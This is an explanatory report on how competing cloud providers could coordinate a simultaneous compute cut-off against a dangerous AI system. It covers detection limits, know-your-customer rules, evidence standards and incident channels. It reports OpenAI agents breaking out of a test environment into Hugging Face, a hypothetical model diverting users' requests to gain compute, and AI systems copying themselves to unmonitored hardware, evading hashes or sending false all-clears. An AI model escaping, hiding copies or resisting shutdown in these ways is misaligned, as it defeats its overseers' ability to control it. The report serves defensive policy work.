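# Coordinating simultaneous compute termination across competing cloud providers

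## When stopping an AI system would need several cloud companies

Several leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their systems largely on computers rented from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A provider can stop an AI system by refusing to run it. In simultaneous compute termination, several rival providers would stop serving a dangerous system at the same time because none of them could stop it alone. There is no public record of rival providers doing this to an AI system, so any account of how it would work has to draw on analogies from other industries, contract and antitrust law, and what went wrong with AI agents during 2026.

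Whether stopping an AI system would require coordination between cloud companies depends mostly on who controls the accounts the system runs in. Often one company controls them and can stop the system by itself.

### How a model runs on rented machines

Cloud computing lets an organisation store and process data on hardware that a provider operates in its own data centres (Ramzanali 2025, *How to Regulate the Cloud*). Amazon launched the modern form of the business in 2006, followed by Google in 2008 and Microsoft in 2010. Their cloud arms, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, are the main hyperscalers, as the largest general cloud companies are called. A GPU cloud is a smaller company that mainly rents out AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic for AI. The trade press calls these companies "neoclouds", and CoreWeave is the best known.

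A trained model is a file of learned numbers called weights. To run a copy of the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of a group of accelerators and starts software that feeds requests to them. A popular model runs as many copies at once, spread over many buildings, and the operator can start another wherever the weights and enough free chips are in the same place. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough hardware can therefore run the model, with or without the consent of the developer, the company that trained it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* concludes that there is no single plug to pull. Below, "target system" means the one AI system, including all its running copies, that the providers intend to stop.

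The two main ways a provider can stop an AI system are suspension and termination. In a suspension, the provider halts the customer's workloads (the computing jobs in progress) and blocks its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open the account) but keeps the data. Termination ends the customer's access to the provider's compute, whether or not the provider also deletes the data. Suspension is reversible, which is an advantage when a provider must decide quickly on partial evidence, because it can restore access if it has picked the wrong customer. In a joint cut-off, several providers suspend or terminate a customer's access at an agreed time.

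### Who rents out the compute

Three providers earn most of the world's revenue from cloud infrastructure services, while a growing number of smaller ones compete for the rest. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26% of that revenue, Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%, according to the Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined 61% was slightly below the 63% reported a year earlier in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), which draws on the same research, lists Oracle and Alibaba next with 4% each, followed by SpaceX with 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2% each. Anthropic is included because Synergy counts part of what AI developers sell as a cloud service.

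Synergy counted nine GPU clouds among the world's 40 largest cloud providers in the second quarter of 2026, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). Fast-growing GPU clouds include CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale. The total number could be higher than nine, since the count leaves out any firm too small for the top 40.

Revenue shares are only a rough guide to where an AI system might be running, because they also cover ordinary databases and web hosting. AI-specific services make up about a third of the total. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026) reports Synergy's estimate that GPU clouds had 5% of the whole market in early 2026 but a much larger share of the AI part. The share of AI data centres is a more direct measure, and Ramzanali reports that the three hyperscalers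 operate roughly six in ten of them worldwide. An agreement among those three alone would therefore leave out a good deal of suitable hardware.

### Why one developer uses many clouds

Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* recounts that from 2019 to 2023, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required it to do all its training and inference (the running of finished models) on Azure. Microsoft could then, in principle, have shut off OpenAI's compute on its own. Demand for compute later outgrew supply, and in February 2025 OpenAI had to stagger the launch of its GPT-4.5 model because, its chief executive Sam Altman said, it had "run out of GPUs". Some months later it renegotiated with Microsoft and began buying capacity wherever it could find it. OpenAI now lists Microsoft, Oracle, AWS, CoreWeave and Google Cloud as its cloud providers, and gives flexibility as one reason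 for using several.

Anthropic similarly trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, which it says gives customers better performance and "greater resilience". That resilience also makes a model harder to stop, because an arrangement that keeps it available when one cloud fails tends to keep it available when one cloud cuts it off.

The table lists the main arrangements. The OpenAI column comes mostly from the company's announcements, including those on its AWS contract, its data-centre partnerships and Cerebras, a chip maker that also supplies computing capacity (OpenAI, 2026). The latest changes to OpenAI's deals come from press reports. The Anthropic column comes from the prospectus for its stock-market listing, as tabulated in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A dash means only that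 these sources name no deal, and Anthropic mentions further deals in the prospectus without describing them.

| Provider | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $38 billion over seven years | At least $110 billion, 2026–2036 |
| Microsoft Azure | Main cloud partner, no longer exclusive | At least $44.9 billion, 2026–2033 |
| Google Cloud | Among its listed clouds | At least $114.5 billion, 2026–2033 |
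| Oracle | Cloud and data-centre partner | – |
| SpaceX | – | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| GPU clouds and other specialists | CoreWeave; Cerebras (750 MW); TensorWave (457 MW) | Nscale (up to $44.6 billion); Lambda (about $41.3 billion) |

OpenAI's cloud suppliers now include companies as small as TensorWave, a GPU cloud. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported in November that TensorWave's contract provides OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years.

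The hyperscalers also sell the models to their own customers. Claude was available through AWS, Google Cloud and Azure by April 2026, and OpenAI's models were too from October, when Google Cloud added them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Google began with a private preview for selected customers, according to Punto Informatico's *Nuovi modelli AI di OpenAI anche su Google Cloud*. A cloud company trying to stop one of these models might therefore have to shut down both the account in which the developer runs the model and its own service that sells the model to other customers.

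Some of the hardware is outside the clouds. Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which outside partners secure the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. A joint cut-off by cloud companies would miss those machines unless the partners also took part.

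### Host, investor, customer and competitor

The companies that would have to agree on a cut-off have their own commercial interests in the AI developers they supply. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as both suppliers and competitors, and warns that they could favour their own computing needs or learn about its business from its use of their machines. All three are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models. Amazon also agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, according to MarketBeat, an investors' site. SpaceX, a newcomer to the cloud business, is also both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor. It rents capacity in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic and trains its own model, Grok 5, in one of them, according to the passage of SpaceX's prospectus in Willison (2026).

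A hyperscaler that cuts off Anthropic loses rental income, damages its own investment and breaks any of its products that depend on Claude, so it has reasons to wait for someone else to act first. It also harms a competitor, so others have reason to doubt its motives when it does act. Its judgement about the danger will look compromised whether it acts or waits, and may well be. A GPU cloud with no model of its own has less of a conflict of interest, but it can be far more dependent if one AI developer accounts for much of its income.

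### A developer that is willing and in control

Most emergencies that are easy to picture do not require cloud companies to coordinate. If the developer agrees that its model is dangerous and still controls its own accounts, it can withdraw the model itself, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. If cloud companies resell the model, the developer can tell each one separately to stop, and they do not need to agree on anything among themselves.

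Developers have been building tools for stopping AI systems. OpenAI has overhauled its emergency procedure since July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios, a monitoring system alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Salesforce's MuleSoft unit sells a product that lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

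Withdrawing a model from sale is only part of stopping it, because the developer may also be running copies internally. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. A dangerous system could be running entirely within that larger share, and the July break-in began in an internal test. A willing developer can stop those copies too, but a cloud company would have a harder time telling them apart from the developer's other work.

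### A developer that will not or cannot act

The situation changes if the developer refuses to stop the system or no longer can. The developer might dispute the evidence, or an intruder might have taken over its administrative accounts. In the most extreme case, the AI system itself has taken control of them. The accounts are still in the developer's name and billed to it, so each cloud company knows which accounts to look for. But each company can stop only the work running on its own machines.

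The rest of the work might also move. Anthropic spent years building what its prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which jobs run on which chips at which provider. Forlini notes that the software lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. It is unclear from public descriptions how the software would respond if one provider suddenly suspended service. Given its purpose, it would plausibly treat the suspension as an outage and move the work to another provider, and a hostile operator in control of it could certainly instruct it to do so.

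Anthropic says that it has consistently had more demand than compute, so moving displaced work to the remaining machines would push out other work. That would slow an honest company trying to keep its customers happy more than it would slow an operator that cared only about keeping the target system running, because such an operator could stop all its other work on those machines.

This is the clearest case for a joint cut-off because there are few providers, they are named in the contracts, and they can already see the accounts they would act on. But suspending a developer's whole account would stop its harmless models as well as the dangerous one, for every business that depends on them.

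### Copies in accounts the developer does not hold

The hardest case is a copy of the system running under somebody else's name, where the developer could not switch it off. A thief might have stolen the weights and rented machines to run them, or the system might have arranged this itself. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes the second possibility in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026). He says an AI system trying to escape its constraints could approach a cloud provider and find a way to run on hardware outside its developer's control. It would either pay for the service itself or run without the knowledge of the people paying.

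A provider can close an account opened by the system or a thief without harming anyone innocent. If the account belongs to an unwitting business, it also contains that business's legitimate work, which is a strong reason to suspend the account and keep the data.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls this scenario "completely unrealistic" for now. He argues in the same article that current top models need massive data centres just to run, and that very few facilities in the world could host one. He would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. His hardware argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for a single copy than for a public service, because serving millions of customers takes far more machines than running the model once. The stock of capable facilities is also growing quickly, as the contracts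 in the table suggest. His objection also partly supports the case for coordination, because if only a limited number of companies own hardware that could host such a system, a shutdown would need to involve only those companies.

Calling the cloud providers would not be enough, because in this case none of them starts with a list of accounts to close. The copy could be at any hyperscaler or GPU cloud, including ones in countries whose companies have no dealings with the developer. Thickstun's example of things getting out of hand is a model that people shut down in one place while it reappears in Russia. Each provider would first have to identify the target system among its customers, probably using information that only the developer or a rival provider has.

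### Why the cut has to be simultaneous

When a developer is willing to shut down its AI system, timing hardly matters. The developer can switch off one cloud in the morning and another in the afternoon. But if an operator or the system itself resists shutdown, each suspension warns them that others may follow. Suppose one provider suspends the system at noon and a second plans to do so at three. During those three hours, whoever controls the system can start more copies with the second provider, or with any other company that has not yet heard. They can also send the weights to a new account or open accounts under new names.

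How much a system gains from a delay between shutdowns depends on what it has to move. Ramzanali points out that transferring large datasets between clouds takes time and that providers charge for it, which would hinder a copy that had to carry its weights to a new host. A developer that already runs its model on four or five clouds has weights in place at each of them, so only the work needs to shift. In practice, "simultaneous" therefore means that the last provider must act before the system can use the warning given by the first shutdown. A holdout is a provider that keeps serving the target system after others have stopped, either by choice or because it does not know about the shutdown, and it gives the system as much time as it needs.

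Providers also have to decide when to shut down copies hidden in other people's accounts. Acting as soon as they have found most of the copies alerts the rest, but the system keeps running if they wait until they have found every one.

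## Confirming the threat and finding the accounts

A cloud provider that hears of a dangerous AI system has to find out whether the threat is real, which jobs on its machines belong to that system, and who else depends on the accounts running them. Providers know a good deal about who pays them and how much hardware each customer uses, but far less about what the hardware is computing, largely because they have promised customers not to look.

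### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) contains the most useful public inventory of what providers know, based on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. The paper proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. A provider would protect the models it hosts, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers say about their work, and restrict access for those who break the rules. The proposal was designed for regulation, but a provider would need the same data in an emergency.

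| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, network addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of hardware rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
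| Code and data, including weights | No, by design | – |

The billing record is the hardest evidence to fake. A thief can rent machines under a false name with a stolen card, but the provider's own meters still count the accelerators and hours used. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, so a very large file arriving in a new account would leave a trace, but the meter would not show what the file was.

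Patterns of activity can show what kind of work a customer is doing. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of accelerators steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet, whereas a model that serves the public must keep answering outside requests. Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns, and it told ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre.

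Heim and colleagues doubt that this figure would hold in a commercial data centre, because researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves on a few hardware configurations. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. Among 10,000 jobs, that rate would mislabel about 500. An operator can also change the pattern on purpose to hide. An architecture is only a type of model, so two models of the same design and size could look alike from outside even if only one were dangerous.

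### What contracts and encryption hide

The most direct way to find a copy would be to look for the weights. The developer could compute a hash of the file, a short string that serves as a fingerprint, and ask every provider to look for files with the same hash. A hash is one kind of indicator, a technical sign of the target system that companies can share. A match would be close to proof that the file was there, but the lack of one would mean little, because changing a single number in the file or saving it in another format produces a different hash.

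To search, a provider would have to read its customers' stored files. According to Heim and colleagues, providers do not access customer data without permission unless they need to keep their machines working or the law compels them. Data-protection law also makes searching harder. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about individuals and is generally looser about information on companies, so a provider has more freedom with a corporate customer's billing records than with the public's conversations with that customer's model.

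Some hardware would prevent even a willing provider from inspecting a customer's work. Nvidia's H100 accelerator and many recent processors have a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Renting machines with this feature is called confidential computing. The feature might eventually help providers, because a customer could use it to prove one fact about its work, such as which model it was running, without revealing anything else. In 2024 this method was still unproven in commercial use. It also needs the customer's cooperation, so in an emergency it would mainly help providers clear innocent customers quickly, leaving a shorter list of those who refused or could not comply.

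Heim and colleagues conclude that cutting off an account is highly feasible and that providers do it routinely. When they wrote, a provider could not cut off a single model unless it could observe the customer's code or data. Without that access, a provider has to cut off the whole account unless the developer helps it target a particular model.

The provider also often doesn't know who a suspension would harm, because it knows its own customer but not its customer's customers. It may not know, for example, that a hospital's software sends requests to a model in the account it is about to suspend. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend that developers record who can use each model, how they reach it, and where it runs. They also recommend that developers agree on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator, with users whose work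 is critical to safety. If the developer is hostile or an intruder has taken over its systems, the cloud companies will be unable to get those records or rely on them, so they would need to hold copies in advance.

### Know-your-customer checks

In a know-your-customer check, a provider verifies who is renting its compute. Banks have long had to verify their customers to prevent money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require something similar of cloud companies.

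The scheme sets a threshold, initially about the amount of computation used to train a model such as GPT-4. The provider converts each customer's accelerator hours into a running total of computation, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before reaching the threshold, a customer must supply its incorporation papers, the names of its directors and the identities of its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and say what the compute is for. The provider checks these details against government registries and sanctions lists, and ends access for any customer that crosses the threshold without completing the process.

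Such records would help find the accounts for a joint cut-off. They could show that two customers with unrelated names have the same owner, or that a company has no real people behind it. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that an AI system might try to acquire compute to copy itself, and that providers should make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

Customers can evade the checks by using shell companies or by splitting a large order into smaller ones, as bank customers did when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day. Spotting an order split among several providers would require rivals to compare customers, which may raise antitrust problems. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Providers might also neglect the checks. US banks largely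 ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

A more basic problem for a joint cut-off is that the scheme covers training but not inference. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order of 2023, would occupy about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. A hypothetical thief running a stolen model on 64 H100s at the same rate of use would need about 230 years to reach that total. O'Brien and colleagues suggest checking new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. That threshold is much lower, but it would still miss the thief.

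Lowering the threshold enough to catch a single copy would also cover a great many ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim deliberately set it high to spare those businesses the burden and to avoid collecting more information than anyone could use. Their know-your-customer checks would therefore identify large customers, whom providers mostly know already, but would help much less in finding a small hidden copy. A light identity check on every renter of AI accelerators would help more, but it would add paperwork and reduce privacy.

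### Customer-identification rules in late 2026

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to write rules for verifying the identities of foreign cloud customers. President Biden extended the plan in October 2023 to cover foreign resellers and the training of large AI models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The department published a proposed rule in January 2024. It would require US providers to run a customer identification programme and report certain transactions with foreign customers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), although the entry relies on a copy from March 2025.

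A different rule, an export control that includes a customer check, took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries. A supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The supplier must also ask about the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

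The rule gives data centres outside the US a strong reason to identify their customers' ultimate owners, and a provider searching for a target system could use those records. But the records concern nationality and ownership, and a thief who rented 64 chips through an American shell company would pass both tests. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau responsible had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to expand its powers.

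Other governments are also asking more of data centres. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would show where capable hardware is, but not who rents it.

### How sure a provider should be

Even with perfect customer records, providers would need to agree on how much evidence justifies a cut-off. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers, regulators and compute providers write a shared playbook. For each kind of incident, the playbook would set out each party's information, available measures, responsibilities and decision-making process, and when each must inform the others. The appendix lists these topics but does not fill in the details.

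An example with invented rates shows why the evidence standard needs care. Suppose 1 alarm in 1,000 is real, and a check catches 95% of real threats but wrongly flags 1% of false alarms. The table shows what happens when 100,000 alarms go through this check and then through a second, independent check with the same error rates.

| | Real threats | False alarms | Chance that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
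| All alarms | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Alarms that the first check flags | 95 | 999 | About 9% |
| Alarms that both checks flag | About 90 | About 10 | About 90% |

After one positive check, the alarm is still probably false, because false alarms are so much more common than real threats that the 1% of them that pass the check far outnumber the 95% of real threats that do. The second check removes nearly all of the remaining false alarms, but it takes time, and requiring both checks means missing about 10 of the 100 real threats instead of 5.

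It can be right to cut access before reaching 90% certainty. At 9%, a provider would make about 10.5 mistaken cuts for every correct one, so cutting is worthwhile on average if it prevents more than 10.5 times the harm that a mistaken cut causes. A threat to many lives could easily pass that test, particularly if the provider only suspends the account and can restore it within hours. But members would soon leave an arrangement that was wrong ten times out of eleven. O'Brien and colleagues also warn of "alert fatigue", in which staff who see too many false alarms start to treat every alarm as false.

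Their remedy is to match the response to the evidence, requiring much stronger evidence for shutdown than for mild measures. For example, after one positive check, a provider could stop an account from renting more machines while it runs the second. Any visible step risks warning the target system's operator, but refusing extra capacity may not stand out when AI chips are scarce and providers often turn down such requests.

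### Why a second opinion may add nothing

The jump from 9% to 90% depends on the two checks making their mistakes independently. If the developer's security team and an outside expert both rely on the developer's logs to decide whether a model has escaped, an error in the logs will probably make both of them wrong. In the invented example, if one in ten of the first check's false alarms has a cause that also produces a false alarm in the second, about 109 false alarms pass both checks instead of 10. The chance that the threat is real then falls from 90% to about 45%.

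Cloud providers can make the same mistake when they treat each other's confirmations as reassurance. If three providers say they have confirmed a threat, but all of them relied on the same bulletin from the developer, there is still only one piece of evidence.

A hypothetical incident in O'Brien and colleagues' paper includes a better second check. To get more computing power, a model secretly replaces requests that users send to its other copies with requests of its own. Staff first notice that users are marking more answers as unsatisfactory, and find that many of these answers concern biology. They then ask a few customers whether they sent biology requests, and the customers say no. The customers know what they sent without consulting the company's logs, so a fault in the logs could not explain their answer. A cloud provider could do the equivalent by comparing the developer's account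 with its own meter readings.

### Forged and self-interested alarms

The proposals concentrate on honest mistakes, but a forger who knows how a check works can design an alarm to pass it, and the check's 1% error rate then no longer applies. A criminal might forge an alarm to extort money from a developer, and a hostile state might do it to disrupt a rival's economy. An AI system or an intruder might send a stream of false alarms so that providers ignore the real one.

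Verifying the sender helps against outsiders, but an intruder inside a developer's systems can send a false alarm with the developer's genuine signature. A false all-clear may be more dangerous. After the provider suspends the account, the intruder can send a message, apparently from the developer's security team, saying that the problem is solved. A provider needs little more than proof of identity to act on a developer's request to stop its own model, but restarting the model after a suspected takeover requires evidence from a source the intruder could not reach.

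A forger can also plant indicators. Heim and colleagues found that customers can fake much of their identifying information, so someone could make an innocent account look guilty by connecting from a suspicious network address or copying a known customer's details. Billing meters are much harder to manipulate from outside. A sensible minimum would be for each provider to find some support for the alarm in records that the sender could not have written. If the copy is small, a provider may find none and then has to rely on whoever is vouching for the alarm.

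Alarms from competitors pose a subtler problem because they may be sincere and still serve the competitor's interests. A false alarm from a hyperscaler could take a competing developer's model off the market for days. These warnings still deserve attention, since another host may be the first to notice that something is wrong. But a competitor's alarm should prompt the checks without counting as one of them, and the competitor should hand over the underlying evidence for someone else to examine.

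A provider can also stay quiet out of self-interest. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider with close financial ties to a developer has unusually strong incentives to collude in false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. A host's report that it has found nothing therefore deserves as much scrutiny as a rival's report of a threat.

### Who could vouch for an alarm

Somebody has to certify that the evidence is good enough to show both that the target system is dangerous and that a particular account is running it. Few organisations can judge both claims.

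The developer knows the model best and can supply the hash of its weights. Its warning about its own product is also unusually credible, because it has much to lose from a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues expect a developer that withdraws a model to lose customers, revenue and reputation, and possibly to face lawsuits. For the same reason, its denial is weak evidence. If the developer's systems have been taken over, nothing it reports can be relied on.

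An outside evaluator is less likely to have a stake in the product. In 2023 the evaluator ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves to other machines. It found that they apparently could not, although they completed many of the steps. Such a test can support a claim that a model is dangerous, but it cannot show which cloud account holds a copy. An evaluator that relies on the developer for access and data is also not an independent check.

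A government institute could draw on intelligence that no company has, and it does not sell a competing model. Its weakness is that a provider in another country may well suspect that its alarm is a pretext for spying or for hurting a foreign competitor. Heim and colleagues cite a Chinese law that obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and US orders in 2022 that made Microsoft give the government access to more than 42,000 accounts.

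A standing panel could combine all of these, with members from evaluators, governments and cloud companies. The closest model in O'Brien and colleagues' paper is the safety board of a vaccine trial. When a participant falls ill, the company running the trial informs the regulator and the independent board, and the trial pauses if either the company or the board finds the illness worrying. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its advice. This can be slow. Regulators in five countries had to agree before AstraZeneca could resume one paused COVID-19 vaccine trial.

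That arrangement is useful because one party can decide to pause, while restarting requires the judgement of several. A cloud provider could similarly suspend an account for a few hours on the word of one trusted source plus some support from its own records, and the panel would then decide whether the suspension should continue. That would suit an alarm about an intruder or a stolen copy, where the facts may become clear within a day. It would work less well if the developer denied that its model was dangerous at all. O'Brien and colleagues list how to settle such disputes as an open question. A panel that had not agreed beforehand on what counts as dangerous would have to do so while the system was still running or its customers were waiting to regain access.

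## How rival providers could warn one another

Once a provider has checked an alarm and believes it is real, it must warn the other companies that may be running the target system. An incident channel is a standing, authenticated route for sending such warnings. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already exchange security information through several bodies, but there seems to be no agreed way for one provider to ask another to cut off a customer. The one body devoted to the most advanced AI has no GPU clouds among its members.

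### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers launched in 2023 to work on safety and security, is the nearest thing to a shared channel. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The three largest cloud companies and two of their biggest AI customers therefore already have a working relationship.

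In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Threats include unauthorised access to a model, so the agreement would cover a warning that a thief had copied a model's weights. A warning that a model had escaped on its own is less clearly covered, though the ability to escape would presumably count as a capability of concern.

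A joint cut-off requires providers to act on warnings as well as share them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response*, a set of slides for a government workshop, distinguishes between the three activities in its title. Incident reporting is usually one-way, from a company to an authority, within a set time after the event. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident, involving the company's own teams and the affected parties. The Forum's agreement falls under information sharing, and nothing in its public description obliges a member to answer a warning by a deadline, let alone suspend an account.

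The Forum's members also joined as AI developers, so Amazon's representative may well be a safety researcher who has never met the AWS staff who can suspend a customer. Companies could easily fix that by naming the right contacts in advance.

### What the members would not discuss

A commercial dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model, has already tested how far the Forum's members will cooperate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed evidence in 2026 that Chinese labs were distilling their models on an industrial scale, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The Chinese labs used deceptive techniques to get access to the American models.

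Each company sees only some of the suspicious accounts, and a customer that one company blocks can move to another. The search for a hidden copy of an AI system faces a similar problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has listed signs that companies could share, including account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashes of the prompts. Most of these would also help identify a target system.

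The members had a strong reason to cooperate. Meserole told Congress that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12 to 18 months down to 4 to 6 months. But he said antitrust law had made members cautious about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

A report from April seems to contradict him. *Frontier Model Forum*, a business blog post relaying Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing detection methods through the Forum. The blog is a weak source, but both claims could be true if the companies shared ways to detect the accounts without agreeing on how to respond, including whether to cut off a customer.

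This case calls for some caution. The Forum would benefit from legal protection, and the Just Security article comes from people who helped develop a bill that would provide it. The article also acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Company lawyers might allow more sharing when a system is attacking hospitals than when a competitor is copying a product. But providers would do better to know whether they would before an emergency, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections for those who share information.

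### Routes through industry bodies and governments

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are member organisations through which companies in one industry warn each other about cyberattacks. The technology industry has had one, IT-ISAC, since 2000. Many centres distribute threat indicators, such as suspicious network addresses, in a machine-readable format, so a warning can reach every member within minutes. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre specifically for AI, under the Department of Homeland Security, but did not specify who could join or what members could ask of each other. It is uncertain whether that centre was operating by late 2026.

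The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, runs an industry programme called the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, whose first partners in 2021 included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for the programme that explains how companies can voluntarily report cyber incidents involving AI to CISA, which can then pass the reports on to other partners. The programme is probably the best existing way to reach all three hyperscalers through a party that does not compete with them. CISA could relay a request to suspend an account, but the recipients could decline it.

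On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the newest document on the subject, which lists ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while a company trains or tests AI agents. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a developer should notify anyone whose systems its agents compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and give those parties' responders timelines and transcripts. It should also share lessons with infrastructure providers, which would include cloud providers, and report to centres at NIST and the NSA.

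The guidance gives developers a reason to make contact, but it does not set up a channel between cloud companies. Its central definition is also poorly suited to a joint cut-off, because it covers incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions and counts actions caused by an attacker as instructed. The definition would therefore include a model that escaped by itself but exclude an identical model that was stolen and obeyed the thief, although a cloud company would want to hear about both.

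*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises the guidance for neglecting victims. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, and none of the victims he lists was doing either when it was hit. Mitiga has an interest in selling protection to victims, but his criticism also applies to a cloud provider that is unknowingly hosting a copy of a rogue agent.

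MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans a standing community on AI incidents, which could run practice exercises, and work on what AI-specific information companies need to share. Participants at the NIST workshop behind these plans warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. They also wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such terms could require a developer and its cloud provider to warn each other without any agreement between competing providers.

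None of these American bodies could reach a copy of a system in China. The US government announced an AI-incident channel with China in September 2026, after a summit between the two presidents. The channel connects governments, so a warning from Microsoft to Alibaba would have to pass through Washington and Beijing, and neither has published rules for forwarding one. The channel could still matter a great deal in a crisis. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) suggests that the attack would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out.

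| Route | Who takes part | What it carries | Speed | Can it carry a request to cut off a customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers, including the three hyperscalers | Model weaknesses, threats, dangerous capabilities | Ongoing exchange, separate from real-time response | Not under the terms made public |
| ISACs | Companies that join, by industry | Indicators of cyberattacks | Minutes, where automated | As advice |
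| CISA's industry programme | US agencies and partner companies | Cyber threats, including incidents involving AI | No guaranteed time | As a voluntary request |
| October 2026 guidance | No members; written for developers and testers | Notices, timelines, transcripts, lessons | Voluntary, apart from existing legal deadlines | No |
| US–China channel | Two governments | AI incidents; details unpublished | Unknown | Only if a government takes it up |

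### The GPU clouds

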